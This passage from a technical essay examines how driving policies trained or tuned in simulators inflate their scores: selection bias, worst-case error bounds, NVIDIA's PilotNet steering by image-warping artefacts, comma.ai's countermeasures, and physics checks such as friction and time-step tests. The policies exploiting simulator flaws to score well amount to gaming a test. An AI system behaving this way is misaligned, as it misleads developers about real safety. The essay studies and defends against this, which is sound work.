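where E means the average over all the sets of simulators that might have come up, and each maximum is over all policies. In words, it is the expected score of whichever policy looks best, minus the true quality of the policy that is best.

This difference cannot be negative. Whichever simulators come up, the winning policy scores at least as high as the truly best one. The truly best policy's score is right on average, so the average winning score is at least as high as the best policy's true score. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. The bias is zero only if the truly best policy always wins or ties.

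An invented example with two policies and two equally likely simulators shows how it works:

| | Score on slippery tyres | Score on grippy tyres | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Late-braking policy | 70 | 100 | 85 |

A developer who happens to have the slippery simulator picks the cautious policy, which scores 90, while a developer with the grippy simulator picks the late-braking policy, which scores 100. The winning score averages 95, but the best policy is worth 90, so the bias is 5 points.

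The developer's position is actually worse than that, because the policy they picked may not be the best one. Half the time it is the late-braking policy, so on average the chosen policy is worth 87.5. Muratore and colleagues call the shortfall from the best available policy, here 2.5 points, the optimality gap. The score therefore overstates the chosen policy by 7.5 points:

expected overstatement = simulation optimisation bias + expected optimality gap

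If the developer averages over two independently drawn simulators instead of one, the expected overstatement falls from 7.5 points to 3.75. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, the bias never grows as the number of simulators increases.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that the real world is another draw from the same range as the simulators, and that the errors in a fixed policy's score average out to zero. Muratore and colleagues concede that nobody can guarantee the first assumption for a real machine. If all the simulators leave out tyre wear, for instance, a road test on worn tyres lies outside the range, and averaging over a thousand such simulators will not change that.

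The sum then includes another term, the chosen policy's average score over the simulators minus its score in reality, which can be positive or negative. If the real road always matches the slippery simulator, the late-braking policy that won with 100 scores only 70 in reality, and the average overstatement doubles from 7.5 to 15 points. If the road always matches the grippy simulator, the late-braking policy does score 100 in reality and the cautious one 90, so neither winning score is overstated.

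A weaker result from decision analysis holds without either assumption. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same bias in choices between projects or investments, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short version of the proof. The winner's simulated score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and its real quality is at most as high. Subtracting real quality from simulated score shows that the simulator overstates the winner by at least as much as it overstates the truly best candidate, in every case and not just on average. So if the simulator scores the best candidate accurately, it cannot underrate the winner. If it underrates the best candidate by 10 points, it can underrate the winner by at most 10.

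### Two robots on a laboratory bench

Muratore and colleagues tested policies on two real machines. One tilts a plate to bring a ball to the centre, and the other moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. They trained all the policies entirely in simulation. For one set, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values for properties such as mass and friction. They trained the rest in many simulators with varied settings, using either an existing method, EPOpt, or their own, SPOTA.

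SPOTA estimates the optimality gap to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains 20 rival policies from that starting point, each on a new set. If the rivals do much better than the candidate on their own sets, the candidate has probably adapted too closely to its own simulators. SPOTA then starts again with more simulators, and stops once the gap is below a chosen limit with about 95 per cent confidence.

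Each policy had 40 four-second trials on the ball machine, from eight starting positions, and 10 eight-second trials on the cart. The single-simulator policies had solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two ball trials and no cart trials, while the policies from varied simulators succeeded in most cases.

The overstatement was nearly as large as possible, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from selection. Measuring that would have required comparing the simulated and real scores of a controller developed without the simulator. Ordinary modelling error clearly contributed. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the simulator's friction value was wrong for the ball machine. On the cart, all the policies did worse than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to a worn plastic gear that no simulator had included. EPOpt's success also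 suggests that the variety of simulators mattered more than SPOTA's stopping rule. Balancing a ball for four seconds is very different from driving, so the result does not indicate how large the effect would be for a car.

### Choosing the best of many versions

Choosing the highest-scoring policy inflates the reported score even when no policy has learned to exploit the simulator. Suppose a developer has several versions of a driving policy, each of which would pass 80 per cent of scenarios in the long run. Their simulated pass rates carry independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Chance alone produces errors of that size if each version drives 400 randomly chosen scenes, about as many as Gao and colleagues tuned on. The developer then reports the version with the highest score.

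The expected inflation is 2 points times the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists these averages for up to 200 draws. For more than 200, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴.

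| Versions tried | Average largest draw | Inflation in points | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 83.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 | 85.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 86.5% |

With 1,000 versions, the reported failure rate is 13.5 per cent instead of 20, about a third lower, although the driving is no better. A single version that the developer chose in advance has no expected inflation. Its score is still typically off by a point or two, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Because the versions are equally good, the optimality gap is zero and all the inflation is simulation optimisation bias.

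Real development differs from this example in several ways, some of which reduce the inflation. Versions of one policy resemble each other, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. An error that affects all versions equally makes every score wrong but gives no version an advantage.

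Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation, because a clearly better version tends to win on merit. In the correction to their 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the expected inflation for three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 if each option is one standard deviation better than the next, and to 0.07 if the gaps are three standard deviations. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case because of a simulation error. In the driving example, if the three versions were 2 points apart, the winner's score would still be about 1.1 points too high.

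The assumption of normal errors probably makes the example too mild for reinforcement learning. With normal errors, further search brings quickly diminishing returns, and even a million versions would inflate the score by only about 9.7 points. A simulator exploit can inflate it by far more. Normal errors would not have predicted the near-perfect scores of Feldt's braking programs. Reinforcement learning also moves step by step towards whatever scores better, including simulator errors, rather than picking at random from a set of finished policies.

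Evaluators can test the winner again on scenes that weren't used to choose it, as NVIDIA did with its private contest scenes. This removes inflation caused by a lucky match between policy and scenes, but not inflation caused by the simulator's physics. If the tyres grip too well in the public scenes, they will grip too well in the private ones, and late braking will work there too.

### A limit on how wrong a simulator can be

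Since selection favours errors that help the policy, one might try to cap the damage by showing that the simulator is never very wrong. A standard theorem does this. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows, for any policy at all:

|real score − simulated score| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_P*R*_max/(1 − γ)²

Each score is the discounted total of the rewards at every step, where γ is the discount factor and *R*_max is the highest possible reward per step. ε_R is the largest error in the reward for any situation and action. ε_P is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any outcome of a single step.

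In the reward term, an error of at most ε_R per step adds up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) effective steps. The dynamics term has the square because a single wrong step can affect every step after it. At each step there is a chance of up to ε_P that the simulation diverges from reality, and after that the simulated car may keep collecting full reward even though the real car has crashed.

The theorem covers policies that exploit the simulator, because the two errors are worst cases over everything a policy could do. This also makes the theorem hard to use. A developer can measure a simulator's average error on recorded drives, but applying the theorem requires the largest error anywhere, including in situations that nobody recorded. The rebuilt simulators of the walking robot had a small average error on recordings, but this did not predict what happened elsewhere.

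The bound also grows too fast with the length of the drive. Suppose that the reward is always right, the simulator runs ten steps per second, and ε_P is 0.001. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version of the standard bound for drives of a fixed number of steps *H*, without discounting. In this example it comes to ε_P*H*(*H* − 1)/2. They also derive a better one, which comes to *H* − [1 − (1 − ε_P)^*H*]/ε_P. As a share of the highest possible score, the two allow the following errors:

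| Length of drive | Steps | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 200 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 minutes | 6,000 | 300% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 1,800% | 97% |

The standard bound of 300 per cent for a ten-minute drive is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100 per cent. The bound is too large because it counts a new divergence at every step, even for simulated drives that have already diverged. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which simulation and reality still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε_P of that share remains after each step, so it never falls below zero. Their bound stays under 100 per cent, but for an hour's drive it is so close to 100 per cent that the simulator could still be almost completely wrong.

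No proof can give a smaller bound, because Lobel and Parr construct a case in which the error is exactly as large as their bound allows. In a driving version of that case, the simulated car never crashes, while the real one has a one in a thousand chance of crashing in each tenth of a second. The two worlds are nearly identical at every step, yet the real car crashes after 100 seconds on average. To rule out an extra crash per million miles at 30 miles per hour, ε_P would have to be below about one in 1.2 billion in every situation the policy could get into, and nobody can measure a simulator that precisely.

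The error measure can also exaggerate small errors. If a simulator predicts a single next position for the car and is off by one millimetre, the simulated and real outcomes do not overlap, so ε_P takes its maximum value of 1. Lobel and Parr mention other work that uses gentler measures for systems in which small differences stay small, which suits a car on an open road better than one about to clip a kerb. Mahajan and Zhang also extend the theorem to simulated sensor readings. This adds a term for further worst cases that nobody has measured, namely how much the simulated images differ from real ones as inputs to the policy and how sharply its actions change in response.

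The theorem is still useful because it shows that small errors matter more over long drives and that the largest error the policy can reach matters more than the average one. But it cannot certify a simulator for road safety, so the remaining option is to compare the simulator directly with real vehicles.

### Policies that developed elsewhere

If a policy was developed without any use of the test simulator, the argument from selection does not apply, and its score could be too high or too low. Experiments with robot arms have found both errors. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies trained by imitation performed four tasks in a learned simulator and in reality, with 20 starting arrangements per task. Simulated and real scores were correlated, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. The starting arrangements came from the range on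 which the simulator had been trained, so the conditions were favourable to it.

*PrimeSim* (2026) found the opposite error. The study ran eight fixed policies from the same 300 starting states in a conventional simulator and in two learned ones. PrimeSim, one of the learned simulators, stayed within 7 points of the conventional simulator for every policy. The other, used as a reference, underrated the three strongest policies. Their success rates in the conventional simulator were 79, 82 and 85 per cent, and it scored them 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points lower, at about 67, 69 and 67 per cent. This put the best of the three last by a fraction of a point. Both sides of the comparison were simulations, so the gaps show disagreement with another simulator, not with reality. But they illustrate how a simulator can underrate good policies in particular, perhaps because it blurs the precise movements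 that make them good.

Log replay can also penalise a cautious driving policy for rear collisions. An unfamiliar policy's simulated score, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence of how well it drives until someone has compared that simulator with reality.

If a policy was trained or tuned on the test simulator, there is reason to expect its safety score to be too high, or its crash rate too low. This justifies discounting the score but doesn't prove that it is inflated, because a harsh simulator may underrate even a policy selected on it. The discount should grow with the amount of selection, so a policy that spent millions of simulated miles in reinforcement learning on the test simulator deserves more suspicion than one that developers picked from ten candidates.

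Independence is also easy to lose. A policy trained in a different simulator is not independent of the test if both simulators use the same tyre model, since it may have learned to rely on the same excess grip. A developer who repeatedly runs an independent policy through the test simulator and fixes whatever went wrong is selecting on that simulator's score. After fifty rounds, the policy is no longer independent, even if it never trained there.

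## Driving policies that exploited artefacts in simulated camera images

Developers at NVIDIA and comma.ai have described driving policies that learned to exploit flaws in a simulator's camera images, not in its contact physics. NVIDIA encountered the problem in 2019 with PilotNet, an experimental lane-keeping network. comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device that runs openpilot, has had to guard against it through several generations of its software.

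### How PilotNet learned to recover from drifting

PilotNet, described in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020), is a single network that takes the picture from a front camera and outputs the path the car should follow. It learned from recordings of human drivers, with the human's path as the correct answer. The recordings lacked examples of how to recover from drifting, which is the usual weakness of imitation learning. NVIDIA therefore altered recorded images to look as if the car had been further left or right, or had pointed at an angle to the road, and paired each one with a path leading back to where the human drove.

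Drawing a shifted view correctly requires the distance to everything in the picture. NVIDIA's program did not have those distances, so it treated the world as flat. It left everything above the horizon in place and slid the rest of the picture sideways, moving the lowest parts furthest.

This is correct for the road surface. If the camera is at height *h* above a flat road, a point on the road at distance *Z* appears *fh*/*Z* pixels below the horizon, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Moving the camera sideways by *d* shifts that point by *fd*/*Z* pixels, which is always *d*/*h* times the number of pixels between the point and the horizon.

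The program makes lamp posts lean. Every part of a post is equally far away, so the whole post should shift by the same amount, but the program shifts the foot by the full amount and leaves the part level with the horizon where it was. The tangent of the lean is *d*/*h*, where *d* is the camera's sideways shift and *h* is its height above the road, however far away the post is. With a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a shift of 20 centimetres tilts every post by about 8 degrees, and a shift of 50 centimetres tilts them by about 18.

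The posts lean towards the side the simulated car has moved to. If they are upright, the car is exactly where the human drove. Since the human's path was the correct answer in training, a network could work it out from the lean of a post without finding the lane.

NVIDIA had known about the distortions from the start. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) described the same flat-ground method and said it distorted things such as cars, poles, trees and buildings, but that this didn't "pose a big problem for network training". That was reasonable at the time, because their car steered itself for about 98 per cent of a typical drive near their office in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns between roads.

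### Better in simulation, worse on the road

NVIDIA also used this method to test PilotNet, in a tool called the Augmented Resimulator. At each step, the tool takes the recorded frame closest to the simulated car's position and warps it to match that position. If any wheel touches the edge of the lane, the tool records a failure. The main score is the mean distance between failures. Human drivers rarely touch the lane edge on a motorway, so a network that kept returning to the human's path would hardly ever fail.

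Until mid-2019, versions of PilotNet that did better in the Resimulator also did better on the road. After NVIDIA added training data, adjusted the network's design and changed how it sampled the data, the simulated distance between failures kept rising, but the real car became less stable, which shocked the developers.

The test set accidentally included some recordings of lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in lane made these lane changes perfectly. The simulated images were free of distortion only along the human driver's path into the next lane, so the developers concluded that the networks were steering by the artefacts.

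Bojarski and colleagues also recognised that their own tuning contributed to the problem. They describe it as "human-engineered gradient descent" that sought to maximise the simulated distance between failures. PilotNet learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but it could still pick up the cue in training because its training images were made with the same warping method as its test images. The developers kept changes that raised the score, which selected the networks that relied on the cue most.

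A real camera produces no such distortions. On a real road, a network that relied on them completely would steer as if the car were always correctly positioned, and would keep going straight as the car drifted out of its lane. PilotNet must have relied partly on the road itself, because it could still drive, though less steadily than before.

Bojarski and colleagues found that networks could exploit the warp even on synthetic images of a flat world, where the geometry is correct, so removing the lamp posts would not have been enough. They attributed this to pixel-level effects that people cannot see. Stretching an image changes its sharpness and grain slightly, and a network may be able to exploit that alone.

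### The MAPA test

NVIDIA named the fault "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA, and devised a test for it. A driver records the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey twice, first near the left edge of a lane and then near the right edge of the same lane. The network then drives both recordings in the Resimulator. It should keep to the same part of the lane in both, but if it is following the artefacts instead of the road, it will drift left in one and right in the other.

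The score is

MAPA = ½ × |(*y*_L − *ȳ*)/*y*_HL + (*y*_R − *ȳ*)/*y*_HR| × 100%

Here *y*_L and *y*_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the left-biased and right-biased recordings, and *ȳ* is their average. *y*_HL and *y*_HR are the human driver's average distances. Distances are positive to the left of the centre and negative to the right.

In NVIDIA's worked example, the human drives 1 metre left of centre and then 1 metre right, and the network drives 0.5 metres left and then 0.5 metres right. The average *ȳ* is zero, so the score is ½ × (0.5/1 + 0.5/1) = 50 per cent. The table gives three other cases with the same human driver.

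| Network's position, left-biased recording | Network's position, right-biased recording | MAPA score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m left | 0.5 m right | 50% |
| 0.7 m left | 0.3 m right | 50% |
| 0.2 m left | 0.2 m left | 0% |
| 1 m left | 1 m right | 100% |

When the human is equally far from the centre both times, the score is the gap between the network's two positions divided by the gap between the human's two positions. A score of 50 per cent means that the network copied half of the human's displacement. Subtracting *ȳ* removes any steady pull to one side, so the second network scores the same as the first, and the third scores zero. The developers point out that a network can score zero and still drive badly.

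NVIDIA's networks often scored above 50 per cent when they had learned from human paths and the developers had tuned them to increase the distance between failures. The test needs few resources and works even if nobody can see the artefact or knows what it looks like. But it only detects networks that steer towards the recorded path, so a policy that brakes late because the simulated tyres grip too well could easily pass.

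### Changing the correct answer

NVIDIA fixed the networks by changing their training target and left the warp unchanged. Human labellers marked the edges of the lane, and the line midway between those edges replaced the human driver's path as the target.

This works because people don't drive exactly in the centre of the lane. According to Bojarski and colleagues, their position typically varies with a standard deviation of about 20 centimetres. The distortion shows how far the simulated car is from the human's path, but not how far the human was from the centre. A network that relied only on the distortion would now typically be about 20 centimetres off, while one that found the lane markings could be exactly right. NVIDIA also chose recordings at random from several cameras, typically three, mounted at different positions on the car. Each camera produces different distortions for the same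 simulated position, so the distortions are a less reliable sign of where the car is.

Networks trained on lane centres scored below 5 per cent on the MAPA test. This fix requires a correct answer that doesn't come from the recorded driver's behaviour. Labellers can mark the centre of a motorway lane, but marking the right moment to pull out at a busy junction is much harder.

Bojarski and colleagues call the repaired networks' road driving "excellent", but they don't publish road figures from before and after the repair or say how much the driving had deteriorated in 2019. "Less stable" could mean a slight weave or many more takeovers by the safety driver. Their chart of yearly progress shows distances between failures measured in the Resimulator. They also report an undated road trip of about 1,300 kilometres, to North Carolina and back, with a single intervention on the motorway. One intervention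 is too few to measure a rate. If interventions occur at random, the true average distance between them could be anywhere from about 230 to 50,000 kilometres.

The account comes entirely from the people who built the system, a lane-keeping network tested mostly on motorways. There is little reason to doubt it, because companies don't usually invent embarrassing failures. It shows that a driving policy can exploit a simulator enough to mislead developers about which version of the policy drives better, but not how often this happens or how many crashes such an error would cause.

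### comma.ai's simulator and the 700-bit limit

comma.ai had the same problem with a less crude simulator. The simulator estimates the distance to each point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from the simulated car's position. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, report that some of the resulting artefacts were correlated with the car's displacement from its recorded position, and that the policy exploited them to predict what it should do next.

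comma.ai's companion post, also called *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, lists where the artefacts come from. The distance estimates contain errors, and the program has to invent whatever was hidden from the recording camera. Reflections and headlights also look wrong from the new position, especially at night. To limit the damage, comma.ai usually kept the simulated car within four metres of its recorded position.

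Instead of changing the correct answer as NVIDIA did, comma.ai restricted what the policy could learn from an image. One network condenses each image into a list of numbers, and the policy sees only that list. Earlier versions of openpilot penalised the first network for passing on too much information. *openpilot 0.9.0*, the company's notes on a later release, says that this penalty needed careful tuning and limited the information only on average. The new version adds random noise to the numbers during training, which sets a limit for every image. Information theory gives the limit as

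*C* = (*n*/2) × log₂(1 + *S*)

where *n* is how many numbers there are and *S* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. comma.ai set the noise so that *C* was about 700 bits per image. With a list of 1,000 numbers, for example, that would be 0.7 bits each, with a signal about 1.6 times as strong as the noise. A small colour picture of 256 by 128 pixels takes up almost 800,000 bits uncompressed, so the first network has to discard nearly everything.

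The 700-bit limit alone cannot prevent the exploit, because encoding the car's displacement to the nearest 5 centimetres, within four metres on either side, takes fewer than 8 bits. However, the image network learns from ordinary recordings, which contain no simulator artefacts. Artefacts don't help with its own task, and it has little capacity to spare, so it tends to discard them, which makes the exploit less likely but still possible.

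comma.ai therefore tested for it as well. According to *openpilot 0.9.0*, the developers estimated distances with different programs in testing, since a policy that relied on one program's errors should do worse with another's. Goff and colleagues also ran their policies in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that draws its own roads and so has none of the artefacts of redrawn recordings. In one of the tests there, a policy that had only imitated recordings passed 5 of 24 runs. Both policies trained in comma.ai's simulators, one in the redrawing simulator and one in a learned simulator, passed all 24.

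Passing all 24 tests is good evidence that the two policies had learned to steer by the road and not just by the artefacts. It is much weaker evidence that they steer reliably, because the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12 per cent. Measuring how much the 700-bit limit contributed would also require testing a policy trained without it.

### What the field trial measured

Goff and colleagues then tested their policies on real roads with 500 openpilot users. The policies controlled only the steering. The team measured the share of driving that users did with the system engaged, which shows that the policies work on real cars and that people are willing to use them.

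Engaged time does not measure safety. Drivers switch the system off for many harmless reasons, such as leaving a motorway, and may leave it on when it drives slightly badly. They are also supposed to watch the road and correct mistakes, so a dangerous error may lead to a steering correction instead of a crash. Rare errors also hardly affect engaged time. If the car swerved dangerously once in every 1,000 hours and the driver then switched the system off for a minute, engaged time would fall by less than 0.002 per cent.

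The policies in the trial cannot have learned only the artefacts. If they had, they would have kept drifting out of their lanes, and people would presumably have stopped using them. A milder dependence on the artefacts, like the one that made PilotNet less stable, could have gone unnoticed.

### From redrawn recordings to generated ones

comma.ai has since replaced the older simulator. *openpilot 0.11*, the notes on a 2026 release, describes the first openpilot driving model trained entirely on images and paths from a learned simulator. The notes also explain why the company wanted to stop redrawing recordings. Every improvement to the policy brought a risk that it would get better at exploiting artefacts, and this limited which improvements the developers could make.

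The older simulator could also reproduce only small changes in speed, so policies trained in it did not reliably settle at a sensible speed on the motorway. Part of the problem was that the simulator didn't properly reproduce how a real car's nose dips under braking and rises under acceleration, which gave policies another unrealistic pattern to exploit. The error was in the car's simulated motion, but a policy would see it as movement in the camera image.

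The new simulator is a network with two billion parameters, trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video. It receives two seconds of recorded video and the car's movements, and generates up to seven seconds of new video at five frames per second. It also receives one second of recorded video from after that period, so that it can produce a path back to where the human driver ended up. *openpilot 0.10.3* mentions a change to the simulated disturbances, made because each training drive has to start from the car's recorded position.

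Generated images avoid the old artefacts, but the learned simulator only approximates the movement the developers command, whereas the camera in the older simulator moved exactly as far as they told it to. The developers therefore need a separate network to check how far the car appears to have moved. The video from the future might also introduce a new cue. In one of comma.ai's examples, a traffic light turns green in the generated video because it is green in the later recording. If the generated images contain clues about what is about to happen, a policy could learn to rely on them, even though no real camera would record them.

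comma.ai expects that a policy "won't cheat" as long as it is smaller than the simulator. The idea seems to be that a small network cannot learn all the peculiarities of a much larger one. But it doesn't have to learn all of them. The lean of a lamp post is a single number, and even a very small network can use a single number. The expectation may turn out to be right in practice, but *openpilot 0.11* offers no test of it.

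### Newer simulators with the same weakness

Policies trained on redrawn recordings can work on the road. *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, an earlier MIT paper, describes policies that were trained on views redrawn from human drives and then drove a full-scale car, including on new roads and in near-crash situations. The policies learned from occasional rewards, without seeing the human driver's control inputs. This may have helped, because a distortion that points back to the human's path is less useful to a policy that isn't trained to copy the human.

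Simulators that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions draw posts upright, but their images still get worse away from the recorded path. *CriticalScenes* (2026), which creates dangerous situations by moving a vehicle in a reconstructed scene onto a collision course, reports missing image regions and malformed vehicles in the new views. Its developers clean up the images with a repair program and check that a detector still recognises the moved vehicle. A vehicle that looks odd but is still recognisable would pass this check, so a policy trained on such scenes could learn to associate odd-looking cars with danger.

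*RAD-2* (2026) warps a policy's internal top-down representation of the scene around the simulated car, not the camera images. This makes simulation much faster and removes the leaning posts, but a simulated car that moves sideways may still need information about places the recording car never observed.

It is hard to tell from simulated scores whether a policy has learned such a cue. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a version of openpilot in AlpaSim, which raised its score there from 0.377 to 0.907. Without further training, its main score also rose in two simulators it had not trained in, from 0.182 to 0.460 in HUGSIM and from 11.2 to 49.4 in Odyssey, so the whole gain is unlikely to have come from some peculiarity of AlpaSim. However, all three simulators reconstruct recorded scenes and may share artefacts, and 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes come from recordings that were also used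 in training.

Gao and colleagues froze openpilot's image network, which had learned from real driving, so it could not adapt to the rendered images. It could still pass signs of blur to the layers they did train. Training could have taught those layers to use the blur, because the teacher program's target path kept the human driver's position in the lane, to within half a metre of the route's centre line. As with PilotNet before the repair, the correct path lay where the images were cleanest. NVIDIA's test would show whether the policy relies on this. It would involve recording one road twice, once from each side of the lane, reconstructing both drives, and checking whether the policy follows the human driver's position in each.

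## Checking the vehicle model, tyre friction and collisions

PilotNet exploited simulated images, but a driving policy could also exploit simulated physics through the vehicle model, tyre friction or collision checks. These parts are easier to test than camera images or other drivers' behaviour because engineers can compare them with measurements of a real car on a test track.

### Kinematic and dynamic vehicle models

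In the kinematic bicycle model, the car turns at a rate of *v* tan δ/*L*, where *v* is its speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and *L* the distance between the axles. The formula has no terms for weight, tyres or road surface, so the simulated car takes the same path on ice as on dry asphalt.

A dynamic model calculates the forces. A rolling tyre produces a sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. The force at first grows in proportion to this slip angle, then levels off, and falls once the tyre slides. In steady, gentle cornering, a typical car turns at a rate of about *v*δ/(*L* + *Kv*²), where *K* measures how much the car resists turning as it goes faster. With *L* = 2.7 metres and *K* = 0.003, the kinematic model overestimates the turning rate by 11 per cent at 10 metres per second and by 100 per cent at 30.

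If the policy only plans a path, a controller corrects much of this error by steering until the simulated car follows it. The missing limit on grip still matters, because the simulated car can follow a plan that needs more grip than any real tyre has.

More detailed dynamic models add several other effects:

- **Load transfer.** Braking at 8 metres per second squared moves about a sixth of a typical car's weight from the rear wheels to the front, so the rear tyres start to slide sooner.
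- **Shared grip.** A tyre has to divide its grip between braking and cornering. With μ = 0.8, the limit is about 7.8 metres per second squared, and a car that brakes at 6 has only about 5 left for swerving. If a simulator applies the limit to each separately, the car can brake and swerve at 7.8 simultaneously, and a policy could learn to rely on that.
- **Actuator delay.** Brakes take time to build up force. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 metres to the stopping distance.

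nuPlan and NAVSIM both move the tested car with a kinematic bicycle model. CARLA, and therefore Bench2Drive, uses a game engine's vehicle physics, with four separate wheels, suspension and tyre friction. This makes CARLA better suited to testing emergency manoeuvres, but only if its settings match the car in question, and a detailed model has more settings to get wrong.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) classifies vehicle models by grading each physical part of a simulated car from 0 to 3. Level 0 means the part has no model. A level 1 model gives the right steady response but not its timing, level 2 adds a lag, and level 3 can also oscillate. ISO leaves users or other standards to decide which level a manoeuvre needs. A level 1 brake model may be enough for keeping a steady distance on a motorway, but it would make a driving policy look better than it is in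 an emergency stop because the brakes would act instantly.

### Why hitting things pays less in driving

Simulated creatures walk by pushing against the ground, so they go faster and score higher if the simulator returns too much force. A driving policy usually gains nothing from a similar error when the car's body hits something. AlpaSim's scoring rule, for instance, gives a drive zero if the car causes a collision, however far the impact throws it. The most spectacular exploits from simulated evolution are therefore a poor guide to what a driving policy would learn.

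The argument is weaker when the drive continues after a collision. CARLA's public leaderboard reduces the score for a collision but lets the car carry on, so errors in the contact physics can affect the rest of the score.

A simulated safety test also assumes that the simulator detects collisions. If the corner of a car travelling at 20 metres per second overlaps an obstacle for one metre, the overlap lasts a twentieth of a second. A program that checks for overlap ten times a second will miss half of such collisions if their timing is random, while one that checks a hundred times a second will catch them all. In training, the timing may not be random. If the simulator repeats a scene exactly, an approach that escapes detection once will escape it every time, and reinforcement learning can reward it. Developers can look for missed collisions without rerunning the simulation by interpolating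 between the logged positions and measuring the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle.

Tyres touch the road throughout the drive, and every stop and swerve depends on the force they produce. A policy can benefit from simulated tyres that grip better than real ones, although it cannot bounce a car along the road as the soft robots bounced along the floor.

### A safe stop that would be a crash

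Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an obstacle appears 15 metres ahead, and the policy brakes as hard as it can. For simplicity, the brakes act at once. The stopping distance follows from speed and friction as before. If the distance *d* to the obstacle is shorter than the stopping distance, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(*v*² − 2μ*gd*).

| Friction coefficient μ | Stopping distance | Result with an obstacle at 15 m |
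|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (simulator) | 10.9 m | Stops 4.1 m short |
| 0.5 (slippery road) | 19.7 m | Hits it at about 24 km/h |

The simulator reports a comfortable pass, but the real car would crash on any road where μ is below about 0.66.

Braking hard was the right decision in both cases, so no policy has exploited anything here. Training makes the problem worse by using up the stopping margin. If the reward includes progress, a policy trained at μ = 0.9 may learn to brake so late that it stops only one metre short of an obstacle. On a real road with μ = 0.8, which is still good grip, it would hit the obstacle at about 9 km/h. Training can therefore turn a small friction error that would hardly matter to a policy that left more room into the cause of a crash.

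A simulation with the wrong tyre friction value may still have accurate arithmetic, a correct energy balance and repeatable results. Tests of the simulator alone would not reveal the wrong value, but they take little effort and detect other errors, so it makes sense to do them first.

### Halving the time step

The simplest test is to run the same drives again with half the time step. If the physics is accurate enough, the results should hardly change. For the car that brakes from 20 metres per second in the earlier example, the simulated stopping distance is 39 metres with a step of 0.1 seconds, 39.5 with 0.05 and 39.75 with 0.025. The second change is half the first, as expected with a simple integration method, and the results are approaching 40 metres.

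The check fails if the stopping distance keeps changing by similar amounts as the time step gets shorter, or if a drive that passed now ends in a collision that the longer step had missed. The clearest sign of an exploit is that the trained policy's score falls as the step gets shorter while the score of a simple policy developed elsewhere stays the same. The swimmers that drew energy from integration errors would have slowed down in this test.

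Only the physics step should change, because a policy that also receives images and issues commands twice as often can react faster, and its score may improve for that reason. Developers should compare pass rates over many scenes as well as individual paths. In dense traffic, a difference of a few centimetres can decide whether the car merges before or after a lorry, and the two drives then differ greatly even if both are realistic.

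### Impossible energy and acceleration

The next check is to search the logs for movement that no real car could make. A 150-kilowatt engine can add at most 15 kilojoules in a tenth of a second. A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres per second has 300 kilojoules of kinetic energy, so on a flat road it can gain no more than about half a metre per second in that tenth of a second. A larger gain means that the simulator has added energy the engine could not have supplied.

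The evolved swimmers benefited from gaining energy, but a driving policy has more to gain from losing it too quickly, as Feldt's aircraft-braking programs did. This second error is probably more important for road safety, so the log check should also flag any moment when the car's total acceleration, √(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²), exceeds μ*g*, where *a*ₓ is the acceleration along the car and *a*ᵧ the acceleration across it. Full braking force that appears within a single update is another warning sign.

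Even when a simulator has no tyre model, as in nuPlan, a short program can reject drives in which the car corners faster than any tyre allows. If the program's assumed limit is too high, it will miss a policy that exceeds the real limit but stays within the assumed one.

### Repeating identical runs

Chance et al. measured how consistently CARLA reproduces the same scenario by running each of six junction scenarios 1,000 times. They used a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and varied the artificial load on the computer. The table gives the largest standard deviation in any road user's position at any moment. The last column excludes everything after a collision and all runs with the computer above 75 per cent load.

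| Scenario | All runs | Restricted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
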